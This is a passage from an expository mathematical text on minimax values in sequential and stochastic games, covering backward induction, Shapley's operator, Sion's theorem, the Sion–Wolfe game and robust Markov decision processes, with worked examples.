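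At the end of play, $L$, $U$ and $W$ all equal the payoff. Now suppose they agree at every position that can follow $h$. Because the families are complete, a strategy from $h$ onwards consists of a move at $h$, if it is that player's turn, and a separate continuation for each position that can come next. There are three cases.

**The controller moves.** For the lower value, the controller picks an action $a$ and a continuation $\sigma'$, and only the adversary's continuation after $a$ affects the payoff. Hence $L(h)=\sup_a L(ha)$, where $ha$ is the position after $a$. For the upper value, the adversary has to fix a continuation $\tau_a$ for every $a$ before the controller chooses. Let $F(a,\tau')=\sup_{\sigma'}J_{ha}(\sigma',\tau')$. The mirror image of the reply law gives

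$$U(h)=\inf_{a\mapsto\tau_a}\,\sup_a F(a,\tau_a)=\sup_a\inf_{\tau'}F(a,\tau')=\sup_a U(ha).$$

**The adversary moves.** The reply law gives $L(h)=\inf_b L(hb)$, because the controller can fix a separate continuation for each move $b$. The equation $U(h)=\inf_b U(hb)$ follows directly.

**Chance moves.** Both players fix a continuation for each outcome $s$, so

$$L(h)=\sup_{s\mapsto\sigma_s}\,\inf_{s\mapsto\tau_s}\,\sum_s p(s)\,J_{hs}(\sigma_s,\tau_s).$$

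We move the infimum inside the sum by the mirror image of the averaging law, and then move the supremum inside by the averaging law itself. This gives $L(h)=\sum_s p(s)L(hs)$. Moving the supremum first and then the infimum gives $U(h)=\sum_s p(s)U(hs)$.

So $L$, $U$ and $W$ obey the same equations and have the same values at the end. Working backwards one move at a time, we find that they agree at every history, including the start. With the notation of the earlier sections,

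$$\underline V=W=\overline V.$$

This explains why all three numbers for the pump were 5. The formula for $W$ there has each reward outside the later maxima and minima. This does not affect the value, because adding a constant or multiplying by a positive discount factor commutes with maxima, minima and averages.

The proof does not require convex action sets or a continuous payoff. Allowing randomised strategies does not change the value either. For any $\varepsilon>0$, the adversary has a strategy against which every deterministic strategy of the controller earns at most $W+\varepsilon$. A randomised strategy earns an average of such payoffs, so it cannot earn more. For the same reason, the controller's guarantee still holds if the adversary randomises.

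The argument uses full observation when the players fix a separate continuation for each next position. A player who cannot tell two positions apart has to use the same continuation in both, so that player's family of strategies is incomplete.

The strategy sets must also be fixed independently of each other. *Mathematical Foundations of Distributionally Robust Multistage Optimization* (2021) formulates a problem in which the opponent's set of available strategies depends on the controller's strategy $\pi$, and notes that the minimum and maximum then cannot be interchanged. The opponent's set is not defined until we know $\pi$. In an alternating game, we can avoid this by writing the opponent's reply as a function of the actions the opponent has observed, including actions that $\pi$ would never take. The opponent's strategy set is then the same for every $\pi$.

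### Reading off good strategies

We can get good strategies from the step-by-step calculation without searching through pairs of strategies. At each of its moves, the controller picks an action that leads to a position whose value is within $\varepsilon/N$ of the supremum. It loses at most $\varepsilon/N$ each time, so it secures at least $W-\varepsilon$. If it has finitely many actions, it can pick the best one each time and secure $W$ exactly.

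These strategies can be simple. Rewards already earned add the same constant to every option, so the best action depends only on the current state, the number of rounds left and, for the second mover, the first mover's latest action. Akian and colleagues construct optimal deterministic Markov strategies for both players this way, and *Generic uniqueness of the bias vector of finite stochastic games* (2016) credits the result for finite sets of states and actions to Shapley.

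McIver and Morgan, in *Results on the quantitative μ-calculus qMμ*, prove a similar result for turn-based gambling games with finitely many states, including games that may never end. In these games, the minimax over strategies, the maximin over strategies and the nested value are equal.

One of their examples is an investor who may reserve some shares at the start of any month and receives them a month later. The share price lies between 0 and 10 dollars and moves at random, under a cap that starts at 10 and has an even chance of falling by a dollar each month. If the investor waits, an adversarial market may bar him from reserving the following month, but not two months in a row. His best strategy is to reserve if the expected price in a month's time is at least the value of the whole game from that point, and otherwise to wait. In the opening position, that means reserving at once if the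 price is 6 or more. With a price of 6 dollars and an even chance of a rise in the first month, this strategy gives an expected sale price of 6.00. Waiting until the price meets the falling cap may seem sensible, but it gives only 4.16 in the worst case.

### The guessing game with a safe option

An incomplete family can change the controller's first decision as well as the value. For example, the controller might first choose between taking a safe payoff of 4, which ends the game, and playing the guessing game as before, moving second.

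Working backwards, the controller can always match, so playing is worth 10 and

$$W=\max\{4,\;\min_b\max_c u(c,b)\}=\max\{4,10\}=10.$$

The controller's strategies, leaving out replies that it never uses after taking the safe payoff, give the following table.

| Controller's strategy | Adversary would pick 1 | Adversary would pick 2 | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the safe payoff | 4 | 4 | 4 |
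| Play, always pick 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Play, always pick 2 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Play, copy the adversary | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Play, pick the other number | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The best worst case is 10, so $\underline V=10$. The controller can get 10 whichever number the adversary commits to, so $\overline V=10$ as well.

Now suppose the display that shows the adversary's number is broken. The controller can then use only constant replies, so the rows for copying and for picking the other number disappear. Without randomising, the controller can guarantee at most the safe 4. The upper committed value is still 10, because a controller that knows the adversary's strategy knows which constant to use. The order of commitment therefore matters now, and the reply law fails at the adversary's move.

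If the controller may randomise, let it take the safe payoff with probability $q$ and otherwise play, picking each number with equal probability. Its expected payoff is

$$4q+5(1-q)=5-q$$

against either number, which is largest at $q=0$. The controller should play and expect 5. It cannot secure more, because an adversary who picks each number with probability 1/2 holds every constant reply to 5.

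| Replies available | Best decision without randomising | Best decision with randomising |
|---|---|---|
| All functions | play, for 10 | play, for 10 |
| Constant replies only | take the safe 4 | play, for 5 |

The step-by-step calculation gives playing as the best choice in every case, because it assumes a controller that can match. It would still do so if the safe payoff were 6 instead of 4. But a controller with constant replies should then take the 6, whether or not it can randomise, since playing would lower its guaranteed expected payoff by at least 1.

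### Endless play with discounting

In an endless game there is no last round from which to start working backwards. With discounting, we can cut the game off after $n$ rounds and bound the error. Let $J_n(\sigma,\tau)$ count only the first $n$ rounds. For rewards of size at most $M$, the earlier bound on late rewards gives, for every pair of strategies,

$$|J(\sigma,\tau)-J_n(\sigma,\tau)|\le\delta_n,\qquad \delta_n=\frac{\gamma^n M}{1-\gamma}.$$

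If two payoff functions never differ by more than $\delta_n$, neither do their lower committed values, and the same goes for their upper committed values. The shortened game has finite length, so both of its committed values equal its step-by-step value $W_n$. Therefore

$$W_n-\delta_n\;\le\;\underline V\;\le\;\overline V\;\le\;W_n+\delta_n.$$

As $n$ grows, $\delta_n$ tends to 0, so $\underline V=\overline V$ and $W_n$ converges to their common value. We define the step-by-step value of the endless game as this limit.

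If the pump runs forever, with rewards still halving each round, a sound pump has $W_1=4$ and

$$W_n=\max\{3+\tfrac12W_{n-1},\;4+\tfrac18W_{n-1}\}.$$

The two terms correspond to running slowly and running fast under a heavy load. Running slowly is better when $W_{n-1}>8/3$, which always holds, so $W_2=5$, $W_3=5.5$, $W_4=5.75$ and in general $W_n=6-4/2^n$. The value of the endless game is 6. The error after $n$ rounds is at most $10/2^n$, which is below 0.01 for ten rounds; the actual error is then about 0.004.

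In the shortened games, the controller runs fast only in the last round. The endless game has no last round, so it runs slowly forever, which is a stationary strategy. This is no accident. Let $F$ be the operator that takes a value $v(s)$ for each state and returns

$$(Fv)(s)=\max_a\min_b\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s')\Big].$$

Akian and colleagues observe that the corresponding operator without discounting preserves order and commutes with adding a constant to every state's value, so it never increases the largest difference between two sets of values. With discounting, adding $d$ to every value adds only $\gamma d$ to the result, so $F$ multiplies the largest difference by at most $\gamma$. Therefore, exactly one $V$ satisfies $FV=V$, and applying $F$ repeatedly converges to it.

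Suppose the controller always picks an action that attains the maximum in this equation. Then, against any adversary, its expected reward over $n$ rounds plus $\gamma^n$ times the expected value of the state reached is at least $V(s_0)$. The second term tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so the controller secures $V(s_0)$ with a stationary deterministic strategy. The adversary can also secure this value with a stationary deterministic strategy, which may depend on the controller's latest action. According to Grand-Clément, the result extends from finite to compact action sets, which in a robust Markov decision process include the adversary's sets of transition probabilities.

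### When a smaller family is enough

Stationary strategies are not a complete family of functions of the history, because they must give the same action whenever a state recurs. They include a good enough strategy for the endless pump but not for the two-round pump, where they secure only $147/32$ instead of 5.

Suppose the controller may use only a set $\Sigma'$ and the adversary only a set $T'$. Suppose also that for every $\varepsilon>0$, $\Sigma'$ contains a strategy that secures at least $W-\varepsilon$ against every strategy in the full game, and $T'$ contains one that holds the controller to at most $W+\varepsilon$. Then

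$$W-\varepsilon\;\le\;\sup_{\sigma\in\Sigma'}\inf_{\tau\in T'}J(\sigma,\tau)\;\le\;\inf_{\tau\in T'}\sup_{\sigma\in\Sigma'}J(\sigma,\tau)\;\le\;W+\varepsilon,$$

so both committed values still equal $W$. This is why one may restrict both players to Markov strategies in a finite game, or to stationary ones in a discounted endless game with finitely many states and actions.

For the reply law, the controller's function only has to earn at least the value of the game, up to $\varepsilon$, whatever the adversary does. It need not be near best for every $b$. If the adversary in the guessing game could also pick 3, and the controller then earned 20 for matching and 10 otherwise, a controller that never picked 3 would still secure 10, though it would fail to exploit the adversary's mistake. The averaging law is stricter. If chance picked 3 with positive probability, this controller would earn 10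 less than it could each time 3 came up, and its average would fall short of the best possible.

There is an exact test for averages. Chancelier and colleagues build on a result by Giner and state the condition for minimisation. In terms of a controller who maximises, it says that for every finite list $g_1,\dots,g_n$ from the family $G$,

$$\sup_{g\in G}\mathbb E\,f(\omega,g(\omega))\;\ge\;\mathbb E\,\max_i f(\omega,g_i(\omega)).$$

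This condition requires the family to do as well on average as someone who picks the best function on the list separately for each outcome. It holds exactly when the averaging law holds with the choices at each outcome limited to those that members of $G$ make there. When a fair coin picks the number in the guessing game, the constant replies fail the condition, because the left side is 5 and the right side is 10. A family that is stable under pasting always satisfies the condition, because the pasted function is also a member.

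The condition may be hard to check directly because it involves both the family and the payoff. Chancelier and colleagues also prove that it is enough to find a sequence of members of the family whose payoffs converge to the pointwise best payoff in a suitable norm. Their theorem covers ways of summarising an uncertain payoff besides the average, such as some measures of risk, provided that a uniformly better payoff is never ranked lower and the summary satisfies a continuity condition.

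### Measurable selection

So far, a strategy could be any function. If the state is a real number, such as a temperature, the average over next states becomes an integral, which is defined only if the payoff under the chosen strategy is a measurable function of the state. Choosing a near-best action separately at every temperature may make the payoff too irregular to integrate. To use the averaging law, we have to choose near-best actions that together form a measurable function of the state, which is called measurable selection.

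If there are only countably many actions and the rewards and transition probabilities are measurable, we can solve the problem explicitly by numbering the actions and choosing, in each state, the first one that comes within $\varepsilon$ of the supremum. The set of states where this rule picks action $k$ is measurable because we can define it by countably many comparisons between measurable functions. The values stay measurable from one step to the next, since suprema and infima of countably many measurable functions are measurable. We can then obtain the strategies as before.

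If there are also uncountably many actions, the supremum of Borel measurable functions may not be Borel measurable. Yu (2022), in *On Strategic Measures and Optimality Properties in Discrete-Time Stochastic Control*, sets out the standard solution for a single decision maker, which is to allow all universally measurable strategies. These are functions that can be integrated against any probability distribution on the state space. For a broad class of cost functions, the Jankov–von Neumann selection theorem then leads to universally measurable choices that come within $\varepsilon$ of the infimum in every state where it is finite, and attain it wherever a best choice exists. The larger class is needed because there may be no Borel measurable strategies, even when the set of allowed state-action pairs is a Borel set.

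A second player causes a deeper problem, because taking an infimum keeps a function within the class this theory handles, but taking a supremum afterwards may not. Yu explains that the standard axioms of set theory cannot settle some of the resulting measurability questions. By adding the axiom of analytic determinacy, Yu obtains near-optimal strategies in a class of minimax problems where the controller does not see the opponent's actions. Most published results avoid the difficulty by assuming that the action sets are compact and that the rewards and transitions are suitably continuous, though some need these assumptions for only one player.

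## Simultaneous moves: when the order within a step can be swapped

Backward induction was straightforward with alternating moves because only one player had a choice at each history. When both players choose at once, neither sees the other's current action, but the nested formula must still put either the controller's or the adversary's choice first, an order the game does not specify. In the guessing game without randomising, the two orders give values of 0 and 10. The values are equal if both players may randomise over finitely many actions.

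### Steps that need no randomising

In some games, the two orders give the same value even for deterministic choices. The Brown University lecture notes *Game Theory* give an example from 1943, when a Japanese convoy could sail to New Guinea by a northern or a southern route and American aircraft had to choose which route to search first. The payoff is the number of days of bombing.

| Americans search | Convoy goes north | Convoy goes south | Worst case |
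|---|---|---|---|
| north | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| south | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Best reply to the convoy | 2 | 3 | |

The largest row minimum and the smallest column maximum are both 2, so it does not matter who chooses first. Both sides went north, and the pair (north, north) is a saddle point, which means that neither side gains by changing its choice alone.

The first round of the pump game also has a saddle point, because the largest row minimum and the smallest column maximum are both 5. Hiding the speed from the adversary would therefore not raise the controller's guarantee. Comparing these two numbers takes little work, so it makes sense to do it first.

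### Von Neumann's theorem

Suppose the controller has finitely many actions $a$, the adversary has finitely many actions $b$, and the payoff is $u(a,b)$. Let $x$ and $y$ be probability distributions over their actions. Von Neumann's theorem is the equation

$$\max_x\min_y\sum_{a,b}x(a)\,y(b)\,u(a,b)\;=\;\min_y\max_x\sum_{a,b}x(a)\,y(b)\,u(a,b).$$

We call the common number the value of the matrix and write it as $\operatorname{val}(u)$.

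*Game Theory* proves the theorem by linear programming, the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Once the controller has fixed $x$, the adversary gains nothing by randomising, because an average of payoffs is never below the smallest of them. The left side of the equation is therefore the largest $z$ that satisfies

$$\sum_a x(a)\,u(a,b)\ge z\ \text{ for every } b,\qquad \sum_a x(a)=1,\qquad x\ge0.$$

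In the same way, the right side is the smallest $w$ that satisfies

$$\sum_b y(b)\,u(a,b)\le w\ \text{ for every } a,\qquad \sum_b y(b)=1,\qquad y\ge0.$$

If we average the first set of inequalities with weights $y(b)$ and the second with weights $x(a)$, we get $z\le\sum_{a,b} x(a)y(b)u(a,b)\le w$. This is the familiar inequality between the lower and upper committed values. The second problem is also the dual of the first, with one variable for each of the first problem's constraints and one constraint for each of its variables. By the duality theorem of linear programming, two such problems have the same optimal value if the constraints of each can be satisfied. Here any $x$ with a small enough $z$ satisfies the first problem's constraints, and any $y$ with a large enough $w$ satisfies the second's.

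The proof also gives a way to compute optimal distributions and to check them. If distributions $x$ and $y$ and a number $v$ satisfy both sets of inequalities with $z=w=v$, then $v$ is the value and both distributions are optimal.

The induction from the last section extends to games of finite length with simultaneous moves. Suppose the lower committed, upper committed and step-by-step values agree at every position that can follow a history $h$. Let $W(h)$ be the value of the matrix whose entries are these values, averaged over chance where necessary. The controller can secure $W(h)$, up to any small error, by drawing its action from an optimal distribution and then continuing as well as possible. The adversary can hold the controller to $W(h)$ in the same way. The lower committed value never exceeds the upper one, so both equal $W(h)$.

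### Sion's theorem and its conditions

Players may have infinitely many actions, and the adversary may be choosing a probability distribution from a given set. Maurice Sion's theorem of 1958 covers many such cases. Let the controller choose $x$ from a set $X$ and the adversary choose $y$ from a set $Y$, with payoff $f(x,y)$. Then

$$\sup_{x\in X}\inf_{y\in Y}f(x,y)=\inf_{y\in Y}\sup_{x\in X}f(x,y)$$

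under the following conditions.

- $X$ and $Y$ are convex subsets of linear topological spaces. A set is convex if it contains every mixture $tx+(1-t)x'$ of two of its members, for $t$ between 0 and 1.
- At least one of the sets is compact. In ordinary finite-dimensional space, this means closed and bounded.
- For each $y$, the payoff is quasi-concave in $x$: the choices that earn at least $c$ form a convex set, whatever the number $c$. For each $x$, it is quasi-convex in $y$: the choices that hold the controller to at most $c$ form a convex set.
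- For each $y$, the payoff is upper semicontinuous in $x$, so it cannot suddenly drop when a sequence of choices reaches its limit. For each $x$, it is lower semicontinuous in $y$, so it cannot suddenly rise.

Von Neumann's theorem is a special case, because distributions over finitely many actions form a compact convex set and the expected payoff is linear in each player's distribution. These games show why each condition matters.

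| What fails | Game | Lower value | Upper value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller's set is not convex | Guessing game; only the adversary may randomise | 0 | 5 |
| Adversary's set is not convex | Guessing game; only the controller may randomise | 5 | 10 |
| Payoff is not quasi-concave in $x$ | $f(x,y)=(x-y)^2$ for $x,y$ in $[0,1]$ | 0 | 1/4 |
| Neither set is compact | Each player draws a positive integer and the higher one wins | −1 | 1 |
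| Payoff is not semicontinuous | Sion–Wolfe game | 1/3 | 3/7 |

Forbidding randomisation breaks convexity, because the set $\{1,2\}$ contains no mixtures of its members. In the game with payoff $(x-y)^2$, the controller wants $x$ to be far from the adversary's $y$. An adversary who moves second can copy $x$ and make the payoff 0, but for one who moves first the best choice is $y=\tfrac12$, which allows the controller to get 1/4. Randomising closes this gap too, because a controller that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability expects at least 1/4 against every $y$.

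Abraham Wald published the integer game in 1945. Both players may randomise, and a win scores 1, a loss $-1$ and a tie 0. If one player commits to any distribution, the other can name a number large enough to win almost certainly.

When the adversary's set is not convex, we can enlarge it to its convex hull, the set of all mixtures of its members. Bäuerle and Glauner (2020), in *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes and Their Connection to Risk Measures*, prove that this leaves the controller's guarantee unchanged when the adversary replies with a probability distribution from the set. The expected payoff is linear in that distribution, so a mixture is never worse for the controller than the worst of its parts. But enlarging the set can lower the upper value. In the second row of the table, letting the adversary randomise lowers the upper value from 10 to 5, while the lower value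 stays at 5.

If the payoff is concave in $x$ and convex in $y$, rather than just quasi-concave and quasi-convex, it needs to be semicontinuous only in the variable of the player whose set is compact. Expected payoffs are linear in each player's distribution, so this weaker condition is often enough. For example, a game with bounded payoffs has a value in randomised strategies whenever one player has finitely many actions, however irregular the other player's set is.

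In continuous-time games, the equality of the two orders at each instant is the Isaacs condition, which has a section of its own below.

### The Sion–Wolfe game

Maurice Sion and Philip Wolfe published a game in 1957 that has no value even when both players randomise. The controller picks $x$ and the adversary picks $y$, both between 0 and 1, and the payoff is

$$K(x,y)=\begin{cases}1&\text{if } y<x \text{ or } y>x+\tfrac12,\\ 0&\text{if } y=x \text{ or } y=x+\tfrac12,\\ -1&\text{if } x<y<x+\tfrac12.\end{cases}$$

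Aspect and Ewerhart (2026), in *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game*, point out that the game can represent a contest over two battlefields in which one side has a head start. They give a lower value of 1/3 and an upper value of 3/7, with optimal strategies for both. A short calculation confirms these numbers.

**The lower value is 1/3.** The controller can guarantee this by picking 0 with probability 1/3 and 1 with probability 2/3. If $y$ lies strictly between 0 and ½, the controller loses with 0 and wins with 1, so its expected payoff is $\tfrac23-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$. If $y=1$, it wins with 0 and ties with 1, so the expected payoff is again 1/3. Every other $y$ gives more.

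No distribution guarantees the controller an expected payoff above $\tfrac13$. Let $q$ be the probability that the controller picks $x<\tfrac12$. If $q\le\tfrac13$, the adversary picks $y=1$. The controller then wins only when $x<\tfrac12$, so its expected payoff is at most $\tfrac13$. If $q>\tfrac13$, the adversary picks $y$ so close below $\tfrac12$ that $x<y$ still has probability above $\tfrac13$. The controller loses whenever $x<y$, so its expected payoff is less than $\tfrac23-\tfrac13=\tfrac13$.

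**The upper value is 3/7.** If the adversary picks ¼, ½ and 1 with probabilities 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, the controller can get at most 3/7, which it achieves by choosing 0, 1 or any number strictly between ¼ and ½.

The adversary cannot hold the controller's expected payoff below 3/7. If the adversary picks 1 with probability at most 4/7, the controller can pick $x=1$, which wins against every other number and gives at least 3/7. If the adversary picks 1 with probability above 4/7, the controller's reply depends on how often the adversary picks a number strictly between 0 and ½. If that probability is at most 1/7, $x=0$ gives more than $\tfrac47-\tfrac17=\tfrac37$. If it is above 1/7, the controller can pick $x$ so close below ½ that the probability of $y<x$ or $y=1$ is above 5/7. The controller wins in either event, so it expects more than $\tfrac57-\tfrac27=\tfrac37$.

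In both arguments, the player who commits second goes closer to ½ than the opponent does, without reaching it. For both players, the payoff suddenly gets worse at ½. Against $y=1$, the controller gets 1 for every $x$ below ½ but 0 at ½. Against $x=0$, the adversary holds the controller to $-1$ with any positive $y$ below ½, but only to 0 at ½.

Restricting the players to a fine grid does not avoid the problem, even though every finite game has a value. Aspect and Ewerhart tried this with the numbers $0,\tfrac1n,\tfrac2n,\dots,1$. With the original payoff, the value is 2/5 for every even $n$ from 4 upwards and 3/7 for every odd $n$ from 5 upwards. For odd $n$ the grid contains no pair with $y=x+\tfrac12$, so they also tried several ways of restoring the ties and obtained 1/3, 2/5 or 1/2, the last of which is above the upper value of the original game. None of these values changes as the grid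 gets finer.

The failure depends on the number in the definition of $K$ being exactly ½. *Finite Approximations of the Sion–Wolfe Game* also replaces ½ with another number $\alpha$, and the game has a value of 1/3 for every $\alpha$ between ½ and 1, and a value of 1/2 for every $\alpha$ between 1/3 and ½. I would still check semicontinuity before trusting a discretised model, because payoffs that depend on who bids slightly more are common in auctions and contests.

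### Shapley's operator

For an endless discounted game with finitely many states and actions, Shapley proved in 1953 that both players have optimal stationary strategies. The proof reduces the game to one matrix per state. Given a guess $v(s')$ at the value of each state, let

$$(\Phi v)(s)=\operatorname{val}\Big[r(s,a,b)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s')\Big]_{a,b}.$$

The operator $\Phi$ turns one list of guesses into another, as $F$ does for alternating moves, but it uses the value of a matrix where $F$ uses a maximum over minima. Sorin's *Discounted Stochastic Games* uses the same rescaled payoffs as Renault's tutorial.

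**The operator is a contraction.** The argument for $F$ carries over, because the value of a matrix cannot fall when its entries rise, and adding a constant to every entry adds the same constant to the value. Let $\|v-w\|$ be the largest difference between two lists of guesses at any state. Replacing $v$ by $w$ changes each entry of the matrix by at most $\gamma\|v-w\|$, so

$$\|\Phi v-\Phi w\|\le\gamma\,\|v-w\|.$$

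As with $F$, exactly one list $V$ satisfies $\Phi V=V$, and repeated application of $\Phi$ converges to it.

**This list is the value.** In each state $s$, let the controller draw its action from an optimal distribution for the matrix that defines $(\Phi V)(s)$. Whatever the adversary does, and however its strategy uses the past,

$$\mathbb E\big[r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})\mid h_t\big]\ge V(s_t),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in round $t$. Multiply by $\gamma^t$, take expectations and add up rounds 0 to $n-1$. The intermediate values cancel, which leaves

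$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t r_t\Big]+\gamma^n\,\mathbb E\,V(s_n)\ge V(s_0).$$

The second term tends to 0 as $n$ grows, so this stationary strategy secures $V(s_0)$. By symmetry, the adversary can hold the controller to $V(s_0)$, so $\underline V=\overline V=V(s_0)$. If the controller's distribution falls short of the best by $\varepsilon$ in every state, the controller loses at most $\varepsilon(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\cdots)=\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ over the whole game.

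Applying $\Phi$ $n$ times to $v=0$ gives the value of the game with $n$ rounds. The best distribution in each round depends only on the state and the number of rounds left, so both players have optimal Markov strategies. Sorin notes that the method also works for finitely many states and infinitely many actions if each matrix is replaced by a one-round game to which a minimax theorem applies. Such a theorem applies, for example, when the controller's action set is compact, its rewards are upper semicontinuous in its own action, and the transition probabilities are continuous in that action.

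### A game with two states

In this example, a guessing game is either open or closed in each round, and $\gamma=\tfrac12$. When it is open, each player picks 1 or 2 without seeing the other's choice. If both pick 1, the controller gets 3 and the game stays open. If both pick 2, the controller gets 7 but the game is closed in the next round. If the numbers differ, the controller gets 0 and the game stays open. In a closed round, the controller gets 0 and the game then reopens.

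Let $v_o$ and $v_c$ be the current guesses for the open and closed states. The matrix for the open state is as follows.

| | Adversary picks 1 | Adversary picks 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Controller picks 1 | $3+\tfrac12v_o$ | $\tfrac12v_o$ |
| Controller picks 2 | $\tfrac12v_o$ | $7+\tfrac12v_c$ |

Subtracting $\tfrac12v_o$ from every entry leaves 3 and $d=7+\tfrac12(v_c-v_o)$ on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the controller picks 1 with probability $p$, it expects $3p$ against 1 and $(1-p)d$ against 2. When $d$ is positive, the smaller of these is largest where they are equal, at $p=d/(3+d)$. So one application of $\Phi$ gives

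$$v_o^{\text{new}}=\tfrac12v_o+\frac{3d}{3+d},\qquad v_c^{\text{new}}=\tfrac12v_o.$$

Starting from zero, the first step has $d=7$ and gives $v_o=21/10$. The second has $d=5.95$ and gives $1.05+17.85/8.95\approx3.044$. The third has $d\approx6.003$.

| Applications of $\Phi$ | Open | Closed | Probability of picking 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.100 | 0 | 0.7000 |
| 2 | 3.044 | 1.050 | 0.6648 |
| 3 | 3.523 | 1.522 | 0.6668 |
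| Limit | 4 | 2 | 2/3 |

We can check the limit by substituting $v_o=4$ and $v_c=2$ into the matrix, which gives 5 and 8 on the diagonal and 2 elsewhere. If the controller picks 1 with probability 2/3, it expects $\tfrac23\cdot5+\tfrac13\cdot2=4$ against 1 and $\tfrac23\cdot2+\tfrac13\cdot8=4$ against 2. The matrix is symmetric, so the adversary can hold the controller to 4 by using the same distribution.

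In a larger game we would not know the limit, but we can still bound the error. Write $v_n$ for the list after $n$ applications. The contraction property gives $\|V-v_n\|\le\gamma\|V-v_{n-1}\|\le\gamma\big(\|V-v_n\|+\|v_n-v_{n-1}\|\big)$, and hence

$$\|V-v_n\|\le\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\|v_n-v_{n-1}\|.$$

After three applications, the bound is 0.4781 and the actual error is 0.4778. The strategy is much more accurate than the value here, since a controller that picks 1 with probability 0.6668 in every open round secures about 3.999.

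The value can be irrational. If the two matches paid 4 and 8 instead of 3 and 7, the open state would be worth $28-\sqrt{528}\approx5.02$. In an alternating discounted game with rational data, the values are rational because optimal strategies are deterministic and the values solve linear equations.

### When the adversary sees the controller's action

So far the adversary could know the controller's distribution but not the action it produced. The two assumptions lead to different formulas for a single step:

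$$\text{only the distribution:}\quad \max_x\min_b\sum_a x(a)\,u(a,b),\qquad\quad \text{the action itself:}\quad \max_x\sum_a x(a)\,\min_b u(a,b).$$

In the second formula the adversary picks a separate reply to each action, so the minimum is inside the average. An average of row minima cannot exceed the largest of them, so the controller no longer gains by randomising and can choose the row with the largest minimum. The formula therefore reduces to $\max_a\min_b u(a,b)$.

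The open-and-closed game has value 4 when neither player sees the other's number before choosing. If the adversary sees the controller's number in every round, it always picks the other number and the value falls to 0. If the controller sees the adversary's number instead, the adversary always picks 1, the controller earns 3 in every round, and the value rises to 6.

Bäuerle and Glauner study finite-length robust Markov decision processes in which the adversary sees the controller's action and then picks the distribution of a random disturbance. They prove that, under continuity, compactness and integrability conditions, the controller has an optimal deterministic Markov strategy, and that the adversary does too if its sets of distributions are closed in a suitable sense. Their controller minimises a cost, so the signs below are the reverse of theirs.

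The example has a single round. The controller picks $a$ between 0 and 1, and the adversary chooses the probability $p$ that the disturbance $z$ is 1 rather than 0. The controller's payoff is $(a-z)^2$, which has expected value $(1-p)a^2+p(1-a)^2$.

- If the adversary sees $a$, it chooses whichever value of $z$ is closer. The controller gets $\min\{a^2,(1-a)^2\}$, which is at most 1/4, at $a=\tfrac12$.
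- If the adversary sees only the distribution of $a$, the controller can draw $a$ uniformly and expect 1/3. It does better by picking 0 or 1 with equal probability, which gives 1/2 whatever $p$ is.
- If the adversary has to commit to $p$ first, its best choice is $p=\tfrac12$, which also holds the controller to 1/2.

The adversary therefore gains 1/4 by seeing the action. This second-mover advantage disappears in what Bäuerle and Glauner call a convex model. In this model, the state is a real number, the action sets are convex, and the costs and transitions satisfy convexity and monotonicity conditions that keep the expected future cost convex in the action. This lets them apply Sion's theorem to each step without randomising. The value is the same whether the adversary's strategy depends on the action or ignores it, and even if the adversary moves first and shows its distribution to the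 controller.

We can see this by reversing the sign in their example, so that the controller earns $-(a-z)^2$ and does better when $a$ is closer to the disturbance $z$. If the adversary sees $a$, the controller's best action is again $a=\tfrac12$, and the payoff is $-1/4$. If the adversary commits to $p$ first, the controller replies with $a=p$ and gets $-p(1-p)$. The adversary minimises this at $p=\tfrac12$, and the payoff is again $-1/4$. The payoff is now concave in $a$, and the order makes no difference.

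Sion's theorem also requires the adversary's set of distributions to be convex, a condition that the definition of a convex model does not include. Suppose the adversary may choose only $p=0$ or $p=1$. A controller that moves first still gets $-1/4$, but one that knows $p$ can match the disturbance exactly and get 0.

### Fixing the transition rule before or after the players move

Sometimes the controller faces both an opponent who acts simultaneously and a transition rule that it does not know exactly. He and Parker (2026), in *Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games*, model the second difficulty as a further player, nature, who works against the controller. Nature may choose the transition probabilities after both players have acted, or fix the whole transition rule before anyone acts. They prove that the controller's value is the same in both cases:

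$$\sup_\sigma\inf_\tau\inf_P J(\sigma,\tau,P)=\inf_P\sup_\sigma\inf_\tau J(\sigma,\tau,P).$$

Here $\sigma$ is the controller's strategy, $\tau$ the opponent's strategy and $P$ the transition rule. The theorem assumes the following.

- The game is zero-sum between the two players and has finitely many states and actions.
- Each transition probability lies in a known interval, and nature chooses independently for each combination of a state and a pair of actions.
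- A transition that is possible under one allowed rule is possible under all of them.
- The payoff is the probability of reaching a target state or the total reward collected on the way there. The players may have unlimited time or a fixed number of steps. With a fixed number of steps, nature's rule may differ from step to step.

He and Parker's proof treats nature as part of the opponent by adding an extra state after each pair of actions, where the opponent picks the transition probabilities. The allowed probabilities form a polytope, and a linear function on a polytope reaches its minimum at a corner, so the opponent needs only finitely many choices in that state. This gives an ordinary finite game with simultaneous moves, which has a value, so the opponent and nature can commit first without loss. Once $P$ is fixed, the remaining game is also finite and has a value, so the controller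 and the opponent can swap order again.

This equality also leads to a practical algorithm. In Shapley's operator, we replace each entry of the matrix by its worst case over the allowed probabilities,

$$r(s,a,b)+\min_{P}\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b)\,v(s'),$$

and then solve the matrix game by linear programming. (The objectives here are undiscounted, so there is no factor $\gamma$.) He and Parker implemented the method in PRISM-games, a program that checks properties of stochastic games, and found that zero-sum games with intervals took about as long to solve as games with exact probabilities.

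The theorem is consistent with Bäuerle and Glauner's example, where the adversary lost 1/4 by committing first, because the two games differ in what is committed to. In the example, the adversary had to fix one number $p$ for all of the controller's actions. In He and Parker's game, nature fixes a separate distribution for each pair of actions, so its transition rule already contains a reply to everything the players might do. If the adversary in the example could fix a function $p(a)$, it would use the reply law from the previous section, with $p=1$ for $a>\tfrac12$ and $p=0$ otherwise, and again hold the controller to 1/4.

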